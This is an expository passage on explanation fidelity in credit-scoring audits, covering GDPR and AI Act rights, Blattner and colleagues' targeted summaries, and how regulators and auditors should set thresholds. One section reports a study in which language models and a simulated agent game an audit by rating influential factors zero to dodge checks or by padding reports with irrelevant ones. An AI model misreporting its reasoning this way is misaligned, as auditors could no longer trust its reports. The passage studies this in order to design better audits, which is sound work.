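In one example, a model scores its decision at 20, based on four attributes. Three explanations each name two of these attributes. One test resets the other two attributes to a baseline and measures how far the score falls. A small fall is good, because it means the named attributes are enough to support the decision. A second test resets the named attributes instead, and a large fall is good.

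| Attributes named | Fall when only these are kept | Fall when these are reset |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 19 | 14 |
| Second and third | 13 | 15 |
| Third and fourth | 14 | 19 |

The second explanation does best on the first test, and the third explanation does best on the second test. A third test compares the weight each explanation gives an attribute with the effect of resetting that attribute alone. The first explanation does best on this test but worst on the other two.

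Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right test depends on what readers are supposed to learn from an explanation. For example, a notice meant for people correcting their records has to identify changes that would help them, while a researcher summarising a model may care more about whether the weights are right. If a rule required 90 per cent fidelity without naming a test, a lender could choose whichever test its notices passed.

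### Explanations in the European Union

Under Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun and Bradstreet Austria. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

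The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A longer, more complete explanation therefore isn't always better, but the ruling doesn't set a maximum length or specify how closely the explanation must match the model. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

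The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the example with four factors, such an explanation could show that correcting the utilisation figure alone would have led to approval, which a US notice can leave out. The lender would still have to choose which changes to describe, because 30 yes/no attributes allow 30 single changes and 435 pairs of changes.

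Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, to make a decision that seriously affects someone. The right can apply even if a person makes the final decision. The organisation has to give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

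Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a lender should check the current text of the Act before relying on the 2026 date.

Neither Article 86 nor the Court's ruling specifies how many reasons to give or sets a minimum fidelity. The phrase "main elements" is about as vague on these points as "principal reasons" is in the United States, and EU lenders have no equivalent of the official US remark that mentions four reasons.

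## Who should set the limit in an audit?

A small difference in an audit's fidelity threshold can change what the auditor sees. The earlier one-leaf surrogate, which accepts every applicant, has 96 per cent fidelity to a model that refuses 40 of 1,000. If the audit requires 95 per cent, the lender can submit that surrogate, which shows no refusals. If it requires 97 per cent, the lender has to add a second leaf and show whom the model refuses. The lender, the auditor, the regulator and the applicants have different reasons for wanting a higher or lower threshold.

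### What each side knows and wants

The lender knows the most about the model and can work out how much fidelity each extra leaf adds, because it has the repayment records and every version it tried. But it also has the most to hide. It can leave an awkward rule out of a short explanation, which also helps protect trade secrets, or bury the rule in a very long one. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) argue in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* that financial firms have to balance accuracy and explainability against compliance as well, so a lender may choose whatever length satisfies regulators.

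US bank regulators still leave much of the choice to banks. Under the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies, each bank adopts the practices that suit its own risks. The agencies reason that a practice that works at one bank may not work at another.

An independent auditor can be more objective, but it sees only what the lender lets it see, and its incentives depend partly on how the lender pays it. Under a fixed fee, a short explanation saves the auditor work, and an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to avoid thresholds the lender will fail. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) nevertheless propose a protocol that combines an explanation's fidelity with its stability when the inputs change slightly, and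 they let the auditor decide how much each counts. They see "no universally correct setting", but suggest giving fidelity more weight in regulatory work.

The regulator knows the purpose of the audit, such as preventing discrimination or bank failures, but it rarely knows any one lender's model well. It may also prefer smaller models than borrowers would want, because small models are quicker to check and a size limit is easy to enforce.

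Applicants know things nobody else does, such as whether a record is wrong or whether they could pay off a debt before reapplying. They benefit from a short explanation that names something they can correct, and from a longer one if they want to dispute the decision. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write that the threshold for an acceptable explanation depends on who is assessing it, and suggest tailoring explanations separately to customers, managers and regulators. This is a good argument for consulting applicants about the length of refusal notices, but a weaker one for letting them set the fidelity threshold in an audit of the whole model, because they can't see how the model treats other people.

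### A regulator who sees only a summary

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, make the most detailed case for letting the regulator choose. In their model, the lender wants the most accurate scores, while the regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between racial groups. The regulator can't read a complex model. It sees only a summary, the weighted sum of a few chosen attributes that best fits the model's scores.

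The regulator can require the lender to use a short weighted sum and dictate every weight, or it can allow any model but fix the weights that the summary must show. Under the second option, the lender adjusts its model until the summary has those weights, and otherwise keeps the scores it prefers.

This example uses invented numbers and is based on one of the paper's cases. Half of all applicants have defaulted before, which lowers their chance of repaying by 20 percentage points. Separately, 30 per cent have a home-equity line of credit, which lets them borrow against their house. On average, applicants with a credit line are 10 points more likely to repay, so the lender wants to reward having one. In a recession they are 10 points less likely to repay, and the regulator cares about recessions. The lender and the regulator agree about everything else.

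The regulator's loss is the average squared difference between the lender's scores and the scores the regulator prefers. If a formula leaves out past defaults, the loss is 20² × 0.5 × 0.5, or 100. If it leaves out the credit line, the loss is 10² × 0.3 × 0.7, or 21. If the lender rewards the credit line, the effect in its formula is 20 points away from the effect the regulator prefers, so the loss is 20² × 0.3 × 0.7, or 84.

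| Policy | Attribute in the formula or summary | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban complex models | Past default | 21 |
| Ban complex models | Credit line | 100 |
| Allow complex models, fix the summary | Past default | 84 |
| Allow complex models, fix the summary | Credit line | 0 |

If a summary could show only one attribute, the most accurate summary of the lender's scores would use past defaults, because they account for most of the variation. But the lender and the regulator already agree about past defaults, so fixing that weight achieves nothing. A summary that shows the credit line instead describes the model much less well overall but removes the whole disagreement.

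Blattner and colleagues compare agnostic summaries, which describe a model's average behaviour, with targeted ones, which focus on where the regulator and the lender disagree. They prove that the best summary is the one that best predicts the difference between the scores the two sides want. An agnostic summary is generally inefficient because it uses up its few attributes on behaviour that nobody disputes. If the regulator is worried about racial gaps, the targeted summary uses the attributes that best predict an applicant's race, even if they predict repayment poorly.

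By the same reasoning, the regulator should ban complex models only if a short formula can predict the regulator's preferred scores with less error than a short formula can predict the difference between the two sides' preferred scores. This can happen when the disagreement is large and spread over many attributes, or when a short formula gives the regulator nearly everything it wants. In the example, a ban does better than the badly chosen summary (21 against 84) but worse than the targeted one.

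A ban on complex models can even create a conflict. Suppose a hospital and the company that sells it a screening model agree about how each symptom relates to a disease, but have different patients in mind. A complex model can be right for both sets of patients, but a short formula has to trade accuracy on some patients for accuracy on others, and the best formula for the company's typical patients may be a poor one for the hospital's. As Blattner and colleagues acknowledge, this assumes there is enough data to train the complex model well.

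### The test on credit records

Blattner and colleagues tested the two policies on about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained the models on 80 per cent of these people, using 518 attributes, and measured the results on the rest. The complex model combined many decision trees. The simple models and the summaries used five attributes each. The lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85 per cent.

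The table shows how much higher the approval rate was for the majority than for ethnic and racial minorities. The last column, calculated from the paper's squared errors, gives the share of the variation in repayment that each model explains.

| Model | Approval gap, percentage points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.5 | 28% |
| Simple, lender's weights | 1.8 | 15% |
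| Simple, regulator's weights | 1.0 | 12% |
| Complex, average-case summary | 0.9 | 21% |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.0 | 21% |

The targeted summary nearly eliminated the gap, and the model still predicted repayment better than either simple model. One of its attributes was the average limit on a person's credit cards. In the summary of the lender's preferred model, a limit one standard deviation above average lowered the predicted risk of default by 4 points, whereas the regulator's weight raised it by 0.8 points. The average-case summary concentrated on late payments and debt collection, which predict default well but are less closely related to race.

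According to the paper's introduction, the simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point, but the results show that 1.0 is the gap that remained. The ban therefore removed most of the gap too. Its advantage over the average-case summary is in accuracy rather than the size of the gap, since the difference between 0.9 and 1.0 means little when each gap has a sampling error of roughly half a point.

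In a second test, the regulator cared only about losses in a recession. Both summaries improved predictions for a recession by almost the same amount, because the attributes that predict default in general also predict who is vulnerable in a downturn. Targeting matters most when the regulator's concern has different causes from the outcome the model predicts.

Blattner and colleagues describe a complex model with a fixed summary as better for both the lender and the regulator than a simple model. In the recession test, that depends on who sets the simple model's weights. Measured with the lender's own balance between good and bad years, the lender's average squared error is 0.131 with the targeted summary, 0.142 with a simple model that uses the regulator's weights, and 0.123 with a simple model that uses the lender's weights. A lender might therefore support a cap on size to avoid a targeted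 audit.

### What the regulator has to know already

The targeted summary works only if the regulator knows which problem to look for. A summary designed to reveal racial gaps may miss a gap between younger and older applicants. The regulator also needs data about the problem. In the credit test, the researchers inferred people's race from their names and addresses. In the recession test, they assumed that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in a downturn and all repay otherwise, which no real regulator could know.

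The model also assumes that the regulator knows how every attribute relates to repayment, so that it can calculate the weights it wants to see. In the test, the regulator trained its ideal model on the same records as the lender. A regulator with that much data could build its own credit score, and its only difficulty would be that it couldn't read or dictate the lender's. Most regulators know less, and if they set the weights from poor data, they could make the lender's model less accurate without making it fairer.

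Blattner and colleagues assume that the lender wants only accuracy, so whatever the summary leaves out is at least an attempt to predict accurately. A lender with other aims could meet the required weights on five attributes and use the other 513 to avoid a particular neighbourhood.

The theory also does not determine how long the summary should be. Blattner and colleagues chose five attributes and found similar results with ten and twenty. Their work is better evidence about which attributes an audit should examine than about how many.

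When a regulator can't predict the problem, it can check outcomes afterwards and, for example, fine a lender whose borrowers default unusually often. Blattner and colleagues suggest combining this with summaries. Outcomes take years to appear, and it is hard to tell a bad model from bad luck by outcomes alone.

### Can the lender's own explanation settle a dispute?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that nobody should use an unreadable model for a high-stakes decision when a transparent model performs equally well. Rao later proved that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Rudin when they say that tools such as LIME and SHAP can misdescribe the model they explain. A transparent model has no separate explanation that could misdescribe it, so the auditor doesn't need a fidelity threshold and can concentrate on whether the model itself is acceptable.

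Rudin's rule would allow a complex model that predicts much better than the transparent ones, so the credit test doesn't refute it. The test does raise the question of how hard the lender looked for a transparent model. A weighted sum of all 518 attributes explained 26 per cent of the variation in repayment, nearly as much as the complex model's 28 per cent. The five-attribute models were less accurate mainly because they left out attributes, rather than because they were weighted sums. A readable model with more attributes might have recovered some of the loss, although complex models with a fixed summary still did better when Blattner and colleagues allowed twenty attributes. Under Rudin's rule, somebody has to show that no equally good transparent model exists, and a lender that prefers its complex model has little reason to search thoroughly for one.

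Sebastian Bordt and colleagues made a related argument in 2022 about disputes in which the person giving the explanation has an interest in the result. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, explanations produced after a decision are ambiguous and open to manipulation, and they can't supply a unique, truthful reason. In the earlier refusal notice, for example, the two permitted methods of comparison gave two-reason lists with nothing in common. A lender can choose the list that is harder to challenge, and the applicant can't prove that the other list is the true one.

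Making the explanation longer doesn't solve this if the lender still chooses the method. A surrogate that closely matches a model overall can also misrepresent how fair the model is. An explanation from the lender may help a customer who wants to correct a record, but in a dispute the auditor should be able to run the model on cases the auditor chooses.

### Checking only what the lender reports

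Auditors rarely have time to check every factor that might have influenced a decision. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that checking only the factors an explanation calls important rewards explanations that leave factors out.

In one study, language models answer a question and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each factor influenced the answer. To check a rating, the auditor replaces the factor three times and calculates the share of replacements that change the answer. The penalty is the squared difference between the rating and that share.

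If every factor has a fixed chance of being checked, honest ratings have the lowest expected penalty. But if the chance is proportional to the rating, rating a factor zero avoids both the check and the penalty. For example, a factor that changes the answer half the time deserves a rating of 0.5. Three replacements can never change the answer exactly half the time, so this honest rating brings an average penalty of 0.083 whenever the auditor checks it.

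A simulated agent that always chose the most profitable ratings gave zero to 36.9 per cent of the factors. When Zhang and colleagues added a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checked, the agent exaggerated factors that had no influence. An auditor who rewards long explanations to prevent omissions may therefore get explanations padded with irrelevant factors.

The remedy is for the auditor to choose some of the checks without looking at the ratings. When the auditor chose 10 per cent of the checks this way, the agent rated about 98 per cent of factors honestly, and the total number of checks stayed the same.

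But ten per cent isn't always enough. Suppose two factors each change the answer half the time. By the paper's formula, more than 25 per cent of the checks must be independent of the ratings before rating honestly beats rating both factors at zero. If each factor changes the answer 90 per cent of the time, about 4 per cent is enough. An auditor should therefore make more independent checks when many factors have a moderate influence.

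The five real language models in the study followed these incentives almost perfectly when the researchers told them the expected reward for each choice, but much less closely when they had only a description of the audit rule. A lender's compliance department has more time to work out the incentive, so auditors shouldn't rely on lenders to overlook it. If a lender names four reasons for a refusal, the auditor should also test some attributes the lender didn't name.

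### Dividing the choice and fixing it early

These arguments favour dividing the choice. The regulator should name the harm to look for and set the minimum fidelity, overall and for each group, because it is responsible for the public aim. The auditor should choose the test cases, so that the lender can't prepare for them. The lender can decide how to meet the minimum, since it knows the model best.

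The regulator should set the threshold before anyone sees the model. In the example of the 40 refusals, a lender that already knows its one-leaf surrogate scores 96 per cent will argue for a threshold of 95. In Blattner and colleagues' design, the regulator likewise chooses the attributes for the summary before the lender trains its model.

A number set this early may turn out to be unreasonable, for instance if no tree with eight leaves can reach 95 per cent fidelity. The regulator can prepare for this by setting a fallback at the same time, such as allowing up to 16 leaves or requiring the lender to name the applicants whom the smaller tree misdescribes. Zhang and colleagues also warn that developers may tailor their reports to a known audit rule, so the auditor should publish the threshold but draw the test cases at random afterwards.

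Publishing the trade-off curve would let outsiders judge the limit. An auditor who knows only that the loan tree CART pruned has four leaves and makes 430 errors can't tell whether four is a sensible size. The full curve shows that a fifth leaf would prevent 10 errors and that cutting the tree to two leaves would add 80. Rudin has similarly proposed that organisations using unreadable models should have to report how accurate transparent ones are. But the lender draws the curve, and a careless search makes small models look worse than they are, so the auditor should recalculate a few points. The curve should also show results for the worst-served group as well as the average.

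A record of each approved increase in size would help control slow growth. A tree that starts with eight leaves and gains one a month has 32 after two years, although nobody decided that 32 was acceptable. The record should therefore give the new total as well as the gain from the latest leaf, and the person approving the increase should compare that total with the cap. Increases are easy to record for a tree, where each new split is a distinct event. Models that update themselves automatically are harder to track because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, it is unclear what counts as a change.

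### What recent guidance asks for

The US guidance of April 2026 supports parts of these procedures but doesn't require any of them. It replaces guidance from 2011 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, so the agencies won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. They treat complexity as a source of risk but don't set a cap on it.

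The guidance refers to thresholds the bank has set itself and doesn't ask the bank to set them before it sees the model. Testing may include comparisons with alternative methods, which could produce part of a trade-off curve, but the bank doesn't have to publish the results. The agencies also recommend that banks document their main modelling choices and have independent experts challenge them. A bank could easily record each increase in size in those documents.

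The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on how examiners should assess credit scoring models.

European supervisors come closer to requiring banks to justify complexity, at least in the models they use to calculate how much capital they need. The consultancy Zanders reports a European Banking Authority principle that banks should avoid unnecessary complexity unless a significant improvement in prediction justifies it. The ECB (2025) clarified its approach to machine learning when it revised its guide to such models, and its criteria include explainability and "justified complexity". Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* lists both among the expectations that remain after the latest update,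 which it dates to June 2026.

To show that complexity is justified, a bank has to compare its model with a simpler one, which gives the supervisor at least two points on the trade-off curve. But the word "significant" sets no minimum improvement. A bank that has already built a complex model will tend to find its improvement significant, so the supervisor would have a stronger test if it stated the required improvement before the bank built its model.
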